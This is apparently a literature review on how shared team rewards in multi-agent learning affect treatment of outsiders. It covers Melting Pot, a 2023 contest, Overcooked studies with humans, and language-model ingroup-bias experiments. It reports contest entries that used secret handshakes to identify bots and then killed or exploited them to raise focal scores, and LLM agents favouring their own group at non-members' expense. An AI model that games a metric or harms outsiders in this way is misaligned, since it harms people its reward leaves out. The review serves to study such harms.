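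Rosseau and colleagues make a similar prediction for agents related to different degrees. When resources are plentiful, they expect any two agents that share a gene to cooperate, and agents that share none to be indifferent to each other. As the population grows and food runs short, agents should favour closer relatives. In their example, agents of type A share 60% of their genes with types B and C, which share only 20% with each other. If scarcity makes cooperation worthwhile only between agents that share more than 50% of their genes, B and C should attack each other. Type A might then mediate, or join one side to wipe out the other.

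If they are right, even a positive weight wouldn't protect a distant relative, the nearest equivalent to an outsider, when food is scarce. But Rosseau and colleagues have not run this experiment. Their agents played only prisoner's dilemmas on networks, where they couldn't fight or run out of food. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé already planned a world with combat and limited resources in a 2022 workshop paper, *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, and the 2025 version still describes it as future work.

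## Tests with unfamiliar agents and humans

Radke's agents only met members of the population they had trained in, so they were familiar with the outsiders whose rewards didn't count. Melting Pot puts trained agents among strangers. Some of the agents that Leibo and colleagues tested in it had learned from a reward that counted every player, so the strangers they met played in positions that the reward had counted.

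### How a Melting Pot test works

Each test puts the agents being tested, called focal agents, into a game world they know from training, with background players, or bots, that they have never met. If focal agents are the majority, the test shows whether their community can cope with a few newcomers. If bots are the majority, it shows whether the focal agents can fit in with the bots' customs. The 2021 version had 21 game worlds and about 85 tests, with two to sixteen players.

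Leibo and colleagues made the bots by rewarding networks for particular events and then writing short programs that switch between the learned behaviours. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleans the river only while other players are cleaning.

The main score is the mean return of the focal agents, so harm to the bots can go unnoticed. Suppose two focal agents and one bot share a territory and collect 10 points each, so the score is 10. If the focal agents remove the bot and divide its land, they collect 15 each and the score rises to 15. The score would also be 15 if they left the bot alone and found 10 new points between them. The returns in these two cases differ only for the bot, which collects 0 in the first and 10 in the second.

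### Agents trained on everyone's reward

Leibo and colleagues reported the bots' returns in an appendix. They had trained a selfish version and a "prosocial" version of each of three learning algorithms, with the prosocial version sharing reward among all the players. On average, the bots earned more when they played with the prosocial version.

The result suggests that when the reward counts all the players present in training, strangers who later take their places benefit too. It doesn't show how agents trained on a team reward treat outsiders, because a team reward leaves out some players. The suite's team games, including its version of Capture the Flag, are zero-sum. Leibo and colleagues excluded zero-sum games from this comparison because the focal agents can gain in them only at the bots' expense.

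There were exceptions. In Chemistry, where players carry molecules around to keep reactions going, and in Collaborative Cooking, the prosocial agents were bad partners because they had never learned the task properly. Leibo and colleagues attributed this to the lazy-agent problem. In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both defect, the prosocial agents greatly raised the bots' returns but made them slightly less equal, probably because some bots found a prosocial player to cooperate with or exploit and others didn't. Returns can become less equal even when every bot gains. If four bots go from 2 points each to 6, 6, 3 and 3, the equality measure that Leibo and colleagues used falls from 1 to about 0.83.

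They also left out all tests where focal agents were the majority, because these had too few bots for a reliable average. This is a serious gap, since a majority has the best chance of ganging up on a stranger.

The prosocial agents earned lower individual scores overall than the selfish agents, although in Cleanup only prosocial agents did significantly better than chance. In Stag Hunt, where an agent benefits from cooperating only if its partner cooperates too, two of the three prosocial versions did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored close to random among the bots. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

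The bots' higher returns may also come partly from exploiting the focal agents. In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, a bot that defects against a focal agent that always cooperates gains 5, while the focal agent loses 1. If both defect, both get nothing. A high background return can therefore mean that both sides are doing well together or that the bots are taking advantage of the focal agents.

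*Melting Pot 2.0* enlarged the suite to more than 50 game worlds and 250 tests, and Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per world instead of once. Prosocial agents again scored lower on average, but they did best in several games, including Stag Hunt, where two of the three earlier versions had failed. Both the learning algorithms and the tests had changed, so a poor result in a single game is weak evidence about shared rewards in general. Agapiou and colleagues recommended measuring the bots' returns but published only focal scores, so their results can't confirm the 2021 finding.

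One case of interference occurred in a set of cooking tests, where an agent that pressed buttons at random scored higher than every trained agent. The bots in these tests were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents obstructed them. The trained agents gained nothing from this, since it lowered their own scores.

### A contest that counted only one side

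*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition held in 2023, based on the suite, with more than 100 teams. Entrants submitted agents for four games with seven to sixteen players. The organisers ran the finalists through 51 previously unseen tests and ranked them by the mean return of their focal agents. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best earlier result.

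The ranking worked as a team reward for the designers, giving equal weight to each focal agent and zero weight to the bots. Entrants could use any method, including hand-written rules, and refine it over several rounds of feedback. The contest therefore gives some idea of what happens when people optimise a team's return among outsiders whose returns don't count, though the optimisers were mostly human designers and not learning algorithms.

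Trivedi and colleagues found that entries with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and that this was worst for entries that used hand-written rules. They describe a video of Territory, a game in which players earn reward by claiming walls. In it, two focal agents kill the only bot and then divide the territory between themselves.

To treat bots differently, focal agents had to recognise one another, so several entrants built in secret handshakes. In the winning entry, each agent started a game of Territory by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed pattern. It took any neighbour that didn't do the same to be a bot, and tried to shoot it if it later came within reach. In Cleanup, focal agents identified each other by forming a line. One then began to clean, which prompted a reciprocating bot to join in. The focal agents then left to eat apples while the bot kept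 the river clean.

Another team taught its agents to identify friends before expanding. It explained that players who die in Territory don't come back, so an aggressive agent can take over a lot of land, but focal agents that attacked each other would lower their own score. A selfish agent would gain from killing the bot and, for the same reason, the other focal agent. Scoring the focal agents together gave designers a reason to protect those agents but not outsiders.

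A third team thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against bots. Its agents couldn't tell the two apart from the images they received, so the team trained them to cooperate with both. This fits the earlier calculation that outsiders are safer when a team can't identify them.

Reward sharing was not the only source of aggression, because the designers of one entry gave their learning agents 1 point for killing another player in Territory and 0.75 for capturing a wall. The contest also had no entries ranked on a single selfish agent's return or on everyone's return. Such entries would have shown how much of the harm came from how the organisers scored the teams. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several measures of social welfare would have been better than one. They had expected learning agents not to exploit the difference between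 focal agents and bots, but had not considered that hand-written rules could.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest scores to estimate each entry's social abilities. Trivedi and colleagues had already labelled each test with the abilities it required, and Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels, including reciprocity and following a convention. Their model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven factors, one per ability. Each factor is the entry's level of that ability if the test requires it, and otherwise the entry's "base chance", which is the same for all seven abilities. An entry with a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity level of 0.5 has a predicted score of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, in a test that requires none of the abilities, and 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.27, in a test that requires only reciprocity.

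The highest-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did particularly well where cooperation wasn't needed. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. This supports the suspicion that leading teams won partly by exploiting the scoring, but the analysis used only focal scores, so it can't show which entries harmed the bots. Tešić and colleagues also warn that few tests required some of the abilities.

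The organisers moved on to language models in *The Concordia Contest*, where agents negotiate and cooperate in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses the same simulator to test whether such agents can find opportunities for mutual gain in unfamiliar situations. This tests cooperative skill, which an agent can lack without harming anyone.

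*CEO Arena* (2026) measures harm more directly, in a simulated market where eight agents compete. It replaces one agent at a time with a simple rule-based one, keeps the other seven and the random seed the same, and compares the results. This resembles the difference reward but also tracks the effect on everyone else. An agent called Sol earned on average $131,550 more than the rule-based agent did in its place, but the market as a whole earned $89,660 less. Another agent, Astra, earned $116,360 more and raised the market's total by $466,680. These are averages over only three runs, and Sol lowered the market's total in just two of them. No agents shared rewards, so the results don't show how team rewards affect outsiders, but researchers could test this in the same way by replacing two team-rewarded agents with two selfish ones.

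### People as partners

Most experiments that pair trained agents with people use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The human partner is unfamiliar to an agent trained in self-play, but the agent's reward includes everything the human earns in the game.

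Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play can produce agents that beat people but work badly with them. In a zero-sum game, an agent plans for the opponent's best reply, so a human mistake can only help it. In their example, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because the human chose badly. In a game with a shared reward, the agent expects its partner to choose well. It picks the option that should lead to 8 points, but the human chooses differently and both players get 1. Good results alongside humans in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag may therefore have come from the agents' individual skill rather than coordination.

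In a test of this, 60 people each played in five kitchens with one type of agent as a partner. Two types had trained only with other agents. The third had trained with a network that learned to imitate human play from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. This third type earned more than the other two in three of the kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two.

Some of the failures looked like aggression. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained only with other agents had usually learned to rely on everyone going round in the same direction. People didn't favor one direction, so agents and humans collided, and the agents kept pushing forward until the human gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for the human to serve a soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one.

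Neither behaviour is hostility in the sense used here, because the human was not an outsider. A soup that arrives late costs the agent as much as it costs the person. The third type of agent supports this reading, since it had the same reward for soups and differed in who it had practised with. If the agents had been gaining from getting in people's way, practice with imitation humans should have made them better at it. Instead, their human partners earned more. (Carroll and colleagues considered whether the imitation humans had helped merely by exposing the agent to more varied situations, but thought this unlikely.)

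Later work has made agents less dependent on their own habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent to work with partners that follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only method tested whose agents did better with human partners than an expert human did, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

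Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchens as well as the partners. They first train a population of agents in self-play across thousands of computer-generated kitchens. These agents develop different conventions. For example, when standing below a pot with an onion, some prefer to move left and others to go up to the pot. A new agent then trains with members of this population and also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next step, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

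Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play in two kitchens with this agent and five others, including one trained with CoMeDi and one trained in self-play across many kitchens. Four of those five had trained in the test kitchens, which the new agent had never seen. It still earned the most with human partners, and people rated it as the most adaptable, the least frustrating, and the one that interfered with them least. The reward was fully shared throughout, so better training reduced the interference people reported without changing whose reward counted.

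### People whose interests the reward leaves out

Even when an agent and a person cook together, the reward can leave out part of what the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup, although tomato soup takes many extra moves in that kitchen. The agent has trained with partners that all make onion soup, because onion soup earns the most points. When it plays with this person, it spoils the tomato soup.

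The reward counts the human's points but not their taste for tomatoes, so this is the closest of the Overcooked cases to an uncounted human interest. But the agent may have spoiled the soup only because it had never seen anybody cook with tomatoes. The paper proposes training with partners who have a wider range of preferences, including ones that earn fewer points. If the agent still spoiled tomato soup after such training, and earned more points by doing so, unfamiliarity would no longer explain the behavior.

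None of these experiments pairs a team that shares its reward with a person whose reward the team leaves out, so there is no direct evidence of how such a team treats a human bystander. In the Overcooked studies, including the 40-person study in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), the human's soups count toward the shared reward. In Capture the Flag, a human on the other side was an opponent, so the agents gained directly from that person's losses. The gap remains even though Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on coordinating with new partners in Overcooked.

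The experiment could use an existing cooking game, with two agents and a person in one kitchen and the person earning points for separate orders from the same pots. Suppose one agent can block the person's way to a pot. If it does, it serves one fewer soup and loses 20 points, its teammate serves two more and gains 40, and the person serves two fewer. A selfish agent, rewarded only for its own points, has no reason to block. If both agents receive the sum of their points, blocking raises each agent's reward by 20. Researchers could train selfish pairs and sharing pairs with the same imitation humans, have both kinds of pairs play with real people, and compare how many soups the people serve.

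In *Emergent Collective Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Attitudes*, Liebana, Lozano Iglesias and colleagues gave agents in an Overcooked-like game individualistic, competitive or cooperative rewards, with no human players. Their preliminary finding is that the same reward can lead to different behaviour depending on the other agents' rewards.

Carroll and colleagues found that agents that practiced with imitation humans used what they learned about people to serve more soup with them. In the three-cook experiment, the same practice could have the opposite effect, because a team whose reward doesn't count the person's soups could use that knowledge to work out when to block the pot.

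## Laboratory experiments with human teams

The two cooks' team would gain if they blocked the person, so the blocking alone wouldn't show whether they wanted the person to lose. Psychologists who study conflict between human groups face the same problem, because people who make sacrifices in such a conflict may want to help their own group, hurt the other group, or both. Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, calls the first motive "ingroup love" and the second "outgroup hate".

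### A choice that helps and harms at once

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, devised by the psychologist Gary Bornstein, a single decision can express both the motive to help one's own team and the motive to harm the other. In a version with two teams of three, each player starts with 10 tokens and earns 2 units of money for each token kept. Each token contributed gives 1 unit to every member of the player's team, including the contributor, and takes 1 unit from every member of the other team.

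Weisel and Böhm (2015) explain in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* that the game sets a player's interests against the team's, and the team's against everybody's. When a player contributes a token, that player loses 1 unit overall, the team as a whole gains 1 unit and the six players together lose 2. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20 units. If everybody contributes everything, each player gains 30 units from their own team's contributions, loses 30 from the other team's and ends with nothing.

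People nevertheless contribute a good deal and, as in Konrad and Morath's contest, the amounts don't show why. If a player weights each teammate's payoff by a and each opposing player's by w, contributing a token changes the player's weighted total by −1 + 2a − 3w. A player who cares about teammates and ignores the other team (a = 0.6, w = 0) gains 0.2 by contributing, and so does one who ignores teammates and wants the other team to lose (a = 0, w = −0.4).

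### Adding a harmless way to help

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, separated the two motives by adding a second pool. A token in either pool pays each teammate 1 unit, but a token in the new pool does not affect the other team's payoffs. The table compares each use of a token with keeping it.

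| Use of one token | Contributor | Each teammate | Each member of the other team | Contributor's whole team | All six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless pool | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Harmful pool | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The harmful pool earns the team no more than the harmless one and only widens the gap between the teams, so a player who wants to help teammates doesn't need it. Players put almost all their contributions into the harmless pool. Letting teammates talk before playing increased contributions to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one.

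In Bornstein's original game, then, many players probably hurt the other team because they had no other way to help their own. The harmless pool also reduced conflict in an experiment where teams of three played repeatedly and half the groups had first gone through a period of heightened conflict.

People's strong preference for the harmless pool suggests that they give the other team some positive weight, or that they dislike doing harm. A player who cared about teammates and gave the other team zero weight would find the two pools equally good, and might well use both.

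*Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* (Mifune, 2022) reports that later studies with this game have repeatedly found no aggression towards the other group. One possible reason is that participants don't see how an attack would benefit their own group. Mifune therefore emphasised this benefit when describing the game, but two experiments with 176 Japanese students in total found no increase in attacks. A sample of that size could miss a small effect.

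Weisel and Böhm found that outgroup hate mattered more when players could hurt the other group by withholding help rather than by actively harming it, especially between groups with strong enmity.

### How common favouritism is

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the experiments on cooperation within and between groups. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group than with non-members. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about a fellow member is more cooperative than one about a non-member roughly 59% of the time.

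The difference was 0.19 standard deviations in dictator games, where one player divides some money and the other can't respond, and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's result depends on what both players do. It was also larger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did. Much of the favouritism therefore seems to come from expecting fellow members to cooperate in return, and less from caring more about their earnings. Balliet and colleagues also concluded that people discriminate more because they favour their own group than because they want to harm others.

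*Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more motivated to trust and cooperate with their own group than to harm another. Concern for reputation raised cooperation with both groups. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) found favouritism in every country. The odds of a generous decision were 4.57 times as high when the other person belonged to the participant's own group. For example, someone who was generous to half of the non-members would be generous to about 82% of fellow members.

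In most of the 20 countries studied, people who generally care about others' payoffs discriminated more than selfish people did. But they aren't necessarily more harmful to other groups. In games where favouring one's own group can hurt another, they favoured their own only when this did no harm, while people who mainly sought their own gain did so even when it hurt the other group.

Favouritism isn't universal, though. In *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025), a field experiment in a mentoring programme, 68% of participants made the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma whether or not their partner came from their own centre. Another 16% cooperated more with their own centre, and 16% with the other one.

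### Could altruism and hostility have evolved together?

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated how parochial altruism might have evolved. Their foragers live in 20 groups of 26. One gene determines whether a forager is altruistic towards its own group, and another determines whether it is parochial, meaning hostile to other groups. Of the four resulting types, only foragers who are both altruistic and parochial fight.

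Each trait by itself leaves its bearer worse off. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. A parochial forager misses the gains from peaceful contact with other groups, which can be worth up to 0.026 per generation to a tolerant forager.

Groups meet in pairs every generation. The chance that a meeting turns hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war is the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting.

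If 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters, and everyone else is tolerant, their meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. A hostile meeting leads to war one time in five. According to the *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, which Choi and Bowles published with the paper, the stronger group then wins with probability 0.6, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, it also kills half of the losing group's survivors and replaces them with its own children.

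Over thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the warlike state, two-thirds of the foragers are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. In the peaceful state, 4% of the foragers are parochial altruists, 24% of meetings are hostile, and most foragers are tolerant but not altruistic. The population sometimes switches between the two states in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

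Hostility and altruism help each other spread because hostility causes wars and altruism makes people willing to fight in them. Fighters would usually leave more children if they gave up fighting, but their sacrifices mostly benefit other fighters because winning groups tend to have more fighters. In the model, inheriting one gene doesn't make a child more likely to inherit the other.

The simulation doesn't require an implausible amount of killing. In the warlike state, about 3.6% of the population dies in war per generation, less than a third of the estimate that Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. They acknowledge that nobody has shown such genes exist. They add that upbringing and teaching can redirect or override human parochialism, so the model would need to include cultural learning before it could support conclusions about people today.

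The claim that neither trait could have spread alone also depends on what the model leaves out. Without conquest, every group stays the same size, so a highly altruistic group can't grow faster than a selfish one. Choi and Bowles also exclude the possibility that altruistic groups send out more migrants. They made these choices to isolate the effect of war, but in doing so they ruled out other ways altruism might have spread without hostility. Konrad and Morath's model, described earlier, even predicts less spite where people care more about their teammates.

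Favouritism can also appear without war or natural selection. In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, simulated players estimate how likely a partner is to cooperate if the player cooperates (p) or defects (q). They cooperate when pb − c exceeds qb, where b is the benefit of a partner's cooperation and c is what a player gives up by cooperating. With b = 3 and c = 1, p must exceed q by more than a third. When players keep separate estimates for each partner, about 84% of choices are cooperative, and group labels make no difference.

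When players instead keep a single estimate for the whole other group, one defection lowers their opinion of all its members. The players then defect against members who did nothing wrong, those members retaliate against the players' own group, and cooperation between the groups collapses. Dividing the population into more groups limits the damage, because each player has fewer neighbours from any one group.

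*The Ontogeny of the Motivation That Underlies In-Group Bias* found ingroup love in preschool children but outgroup hate only after the sixth birthday. The two motives could still have evolved together, since traits that evolve together can appear at different ages.

The experiments with a harmless pool don't refute Choi and Bowles either. Hostility spreads in their model because it helps a group win wars and take over territory, whereas the harmful pool earns a team no more than the harmless one. Someone who attacks only when it benefits their group would have no reason to use the harmful pool. The experiments are evidence against a general urge to harm other groups, but they don't show how people behave when harming another group benefits their own.

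### When people do harm others

Romano, Gross and De Dreu studied harm that benefits the attacker in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (2024). An attacker and a defender each had 10 units and decided how many to spend on the contest. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took whatever the defender had left. For example, an attacker who spent 4 units against a defender who spent 3 would end with 6 + 7 = 13 units, and the defender would end with nothing.

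In the main study, 12,863 people in 51 countries played against compatriots, people from named foreign countries and strangers of unknown nationality. They spent more against compatriots, by 0.24 standard deviations in attack and 0.20 in defence. Romano and colleagues had predicted that people would compete less with compatriots.

A study of 552 people in Kenya included the Luo and the Kikuyu, two communities with a history of violent conflict. Participants spent more on defence against members of their own community than against others, but spending on attack did not differ significantly. A history of conflict between the communities didn't change this pattern. In a British study, people entrusted more money to compatriots than to foreigners, but also spent more on attacking compatriots.

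The reason seems to be competition over resources. People were harsher towards compatriots the more they saw them, relative to foreigners, as competitors for scarce resources. This evidence is correlational because the researchers measured feelings of scarcity but did not vary them, though it is consistent with the fights over scarce food in Baker's Oasis game.

Romano and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to groups of four and let them pay to reduce other people's earnings, with each unit spent costing the target three. Participants deducted more from low earners in their own group than from low earners in the other group, but among people who earned more than they did, they deducted more from members of the other group. A bonus for the group that contributed more to its common pool made people favour their own group more when contributing. A personal bonus for the highest earner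 in each group had no effect on deductions, so the role of status remains uncertain.

Other experiments find extra harm to outsiders. In money-burning games, participants can destroy other people's earnings. Across 46 such studies with about 15,000 participants, people discriminated against members of other groups, and those who started at a disadvantage destroyed more. Choi and Bowles also cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people punished someone for being ungenerous to a member of their own language group, and punished more severely if the offender came from another group.

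### The same game with trained agents

An experimenter decides what participants earn, but participants already have their own concern for other people. The designer of a learning agent sets that concern through the reward. People's avoidance of the harmful pool is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave, but researchers could train agents in the same game. The table shows how contributing one token would change an agent's reward under four training schemes.

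| What the agent's reward counts | Harmless pool | Harmful pool | Best use of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | −1 | −1 | Keep it |
| Its team's total | +1 | +1 | Either pool |
| The total of all six players | +1 | −2 | Harmless pool |
| Its team's total minus the other team's | +1 | +4 | Harmful pool |

A team-rewarded agent has no reason to avoid the harmful pool, as people do, so chance in training would decide which pool it used. The test would be more informative if the harmful pool paid each teammate 1.1 units instead of 1. A team-rewarded agent would then choose that pool to gain 0.3 units for its team, although the other team would lose 3. An agent would choose the harmless pool only if its reward gave each opposing player a weight above 0.1.

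If the harmful pool paid 0.9 instead, an agent that gave the other team zero weight would do better with the harmless one. An agent that kept using the harmful pool would then either be giving the other team a weight below −0.1 or be acting out of habit.

People's favouritism toward their own group may not carry over to artificial agents. Much of it depends on expecting fellow members to return a favour, and an agent with no memory of its partners can't learn whom to expect that from. People also respond to group labels that an experimenter has just assigned at random, but a label means nothing to a network until training makes it useful. Language models may differ, because they learn from what people have written about their own groups and others.

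## Language-model agents and outsiders

If language models have learned group favouritism from human writing, a group label alone should affect their choices. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* with 64 agents running on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a student in one of two arbitrary groups. The groups existed only in the prompt, so "member" and "non-member" describe the agents' relation to a group better than "insider" and "outsider".

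In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which gave points to two other students. The agent received none of these points and knew only each recipient's group. Column 7 gave both recipients the same amount. When one recipient was in the agent's group and the other was not, lower-numbered columns gave more to the member and less to the non-member. Under the three exchange rates, the non-member lost two points, one point or half a point for every point the member gained between most neighbouring columns.

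| Non-member's loss per point gained by the member | Payoffs in column 7 (member, non-member) | Mean column for two members | Mean column for a member and a non-member agent | Payoffs in the nearest column | Mean column for a member and a "human" non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0 | 6.78 | 4.67 | 4, −5 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 12, 12 | 6.84 | 4.17 | 15, 9 | 6.72 |
| 1/2 | −2, −2 | 6.78 | 2.84 | 11, −10 | 6.95 |

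When both recipients came from the same group, the agents split the points almost evenly, whether or not it was their own group. When only one recipient was from their group, they favoured that member, and more strongly when the non-member lost less as a result. At the lowest rate of loss for the non-member, one agent chose column 7 for two members and for two non-members. For a mixed pair it chose column 1, which gave its groupmate 19 points and took 14 from the other student, and explained that it wanted to support its own group.

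At the exchange rate that is worst for the non-member, each step below column 6 gives the member 2 points and takes 4 from the non-member. Such a step raises the weighted total only if a non-member counts less than half as much as a member. The mean was 4.67, so some agents took such steps. But every gain for the member came with a loss for the non-member, as in Bornstein's original game with human teams, so the choices don't show whether the agents were indifferent to non-members or wanted to hurt them.

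The prompt may also have encouraged favouritism by telling the agents that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to them. Recipients never learned who had given them points, so they could not return favours directly, but an agent might still have expected group members to look after one another. That expectation explains much of the favouritism in experiments with people.

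### When the other group is human

In a second setting, all 64 agents belonged to one group and the prompt described the other group as entirely human. The favouritism disappeared at all three exchange rates. The agents didn't favour the humans either, since their choices stayed close to the even split.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm about treating humans that the model learned in training and applies only when it believes a human is present. When they made the agents doubt that a human was present, the bias returned at every exchange rate. A filter on unverified identity claims removed it again.

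No people took part, so the experiment concerns only what the agents believed. If an agent believes a "human" is another simulated student, it is in the same situation as in the first setting, and its choice doesn't show any particular hostility towards people, though a real person in that position would still lose the points.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the agents spared the humans because they were human or because the word "human" made the model more careful in general. In the human setting, the agents' own group included no humans. Putting humans and agents in both groups would show whether an agent still favours a member over a non-member when both are human.

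### Stakes, history and reputation

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) argues that experiments overstate the effect of a group label when agents give up nothing by favoring their group. Chen put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them share points for ten rounds. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide 10 points between a member of its group and a non-member. In one version, the agent had to give all the points away, so it lost nothing by favoring its group. In the other, it could keep some. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

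On gpt-4.1-mini, the label alone made agents give the member 6.2 points more than the non-member when giving was free, but only 1.8 points more when they could keep points. The ten rounds of shared history had the opposite pattern, adding 0.4 points of favouritism when giving was free and 3.8 when agents could keep points. Across the twelve models with a large label effect, the median label effect fell from about 6 points when giving was free to about 2 when agents could keep points.

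Part of this drop arises because agents who kept points had fewer to give away. In one check, agents with no history kept about four points and favoured the member by about 2.6. Assuming they would have shown no favouritism without the label, the member received about 4.3 of the remaining 6 points and the non-member 1.7. The member's share of the points given away was about 72%, compared with 81% in the version where giving did not reduce the agents' own points. The label mattered less when giving did reduce their points, but the difference in points overstates the change.

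Agents also gave away more points when they had a history. On most models they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history and at most 2.8 with one, which left more to distribute unevenly. This doesn't fully account for the effect of history, because several of the newer models gave non-members nothing after watching each group favour itself.

To find out which parts of the history mattered, Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones. For five of the eighteen models, the table shows how many more points the agent then gave the member than the non-member. A negative number means the agent favoured the non-member. In the script for the last column, each group favoured its own members, but this member had been stingy to the agent and this non-member had been generous.

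| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Agent's group favoured the other group | Stingy member, generous non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5.7 | 0.9 | −5.6 | 2.1 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after watching their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behaviour they had observed. Agents that had seen groups favour themselves also favoured unfamiliar agents with their own group's label.

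Eleven of the fifteen models gave more to a generous non-member than to a stingy member, while the four smallest favored the member of their own group. The stronger models can therefore treat a cooperative non-member better than they treat its group, which is impossible in the models of group reputation described earlier.

An agent may seem impartial only because the agents around it were impartial. In the live rounds, gpt-6-astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Every agent in its society opened with an even split, so none of them saw favouritism. After a scripted history of favouritism, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was more resistant to favouritism towards its own group, hardly copying it even though it did copy generosity towards the other group.

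Chen also scripted rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points on gpt-4o and fell by 2.0 on gpt-5.1, with no general trend. When two members of the agent's own group targeted it instead, the agent on most models kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points and did not shift its giving to non-members.

Agents running on the stronger models also favored established members of their own group over newcomers. When they divided points between an established member and one who had just joined, they gave the established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1.

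The size of the history effect depends on how Chen worded the task. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect in gpt-4.1-mini, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for nine models that showed the effect under every wording.

### Where the two studies conflict

Both studies found that labels produce favouritism in gpt-4o-mini when the giver loses nothing by giving. Chen measured this favouritism at 2.7 points out of 10. The studies differ on the cause. Wang and colleagues call the bias an intrinsic tendency, absorbed from human data and hard to remove. Chen found that a history of even splits reduced the same model's favouritism to 0.9 points, and that a history of generosity to the other group reversed it.

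This is good evidence against a fixed tendency, but Chen's scripted tests didn't repeat Wang and colleagues' task, because Chen hid the labels and let agents keep points.

The studies also disagree about whether bias grows over time. It grew over repeated trials in Wang and colleagues' all-agent setting, but ten rounds of live history did not increase it for gpt-4o-mini in Chen's free version. The results differ possibly because Wang and colleagues' agents wrote a reflection after every trial and stored it in memory. In Chen's experiment, gpt-4o-mini favoured members by 4.5 points after a script that contained only its own past favouritism. Wang and colleagues' agents may likewise have been following their own record, though neither study tested this.

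Chen has better evidence on what drives favouritism because it tests far more models and its conditions differ in one respect at a time. But Chen's agents could only withhold points, while Wang and colleagues' agents could push a non-member's payoff below zero. Chen also had no human recipients, so we don't know how agents would treat humans if being fair meant losing points. An experimenter could test this by deducting a point or two from the agent when it chooses the even split, then comparing how it treats human and agent non-members.

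### What a prompt can't teach

In both studies, the points are numbers in a prompt. Giving them away or keeping them doesn't change the model, so even Chen's stakes are hypothetical. A team reward in training would change the model. Studies that assign groups by prompt therefore measure what a model brings from earlier training and how it responds to a described situation, not what it would learn about non-members from a team reward. Because these studies show that favouritism can exist before any such training, a researcher has to measure it both before and after.

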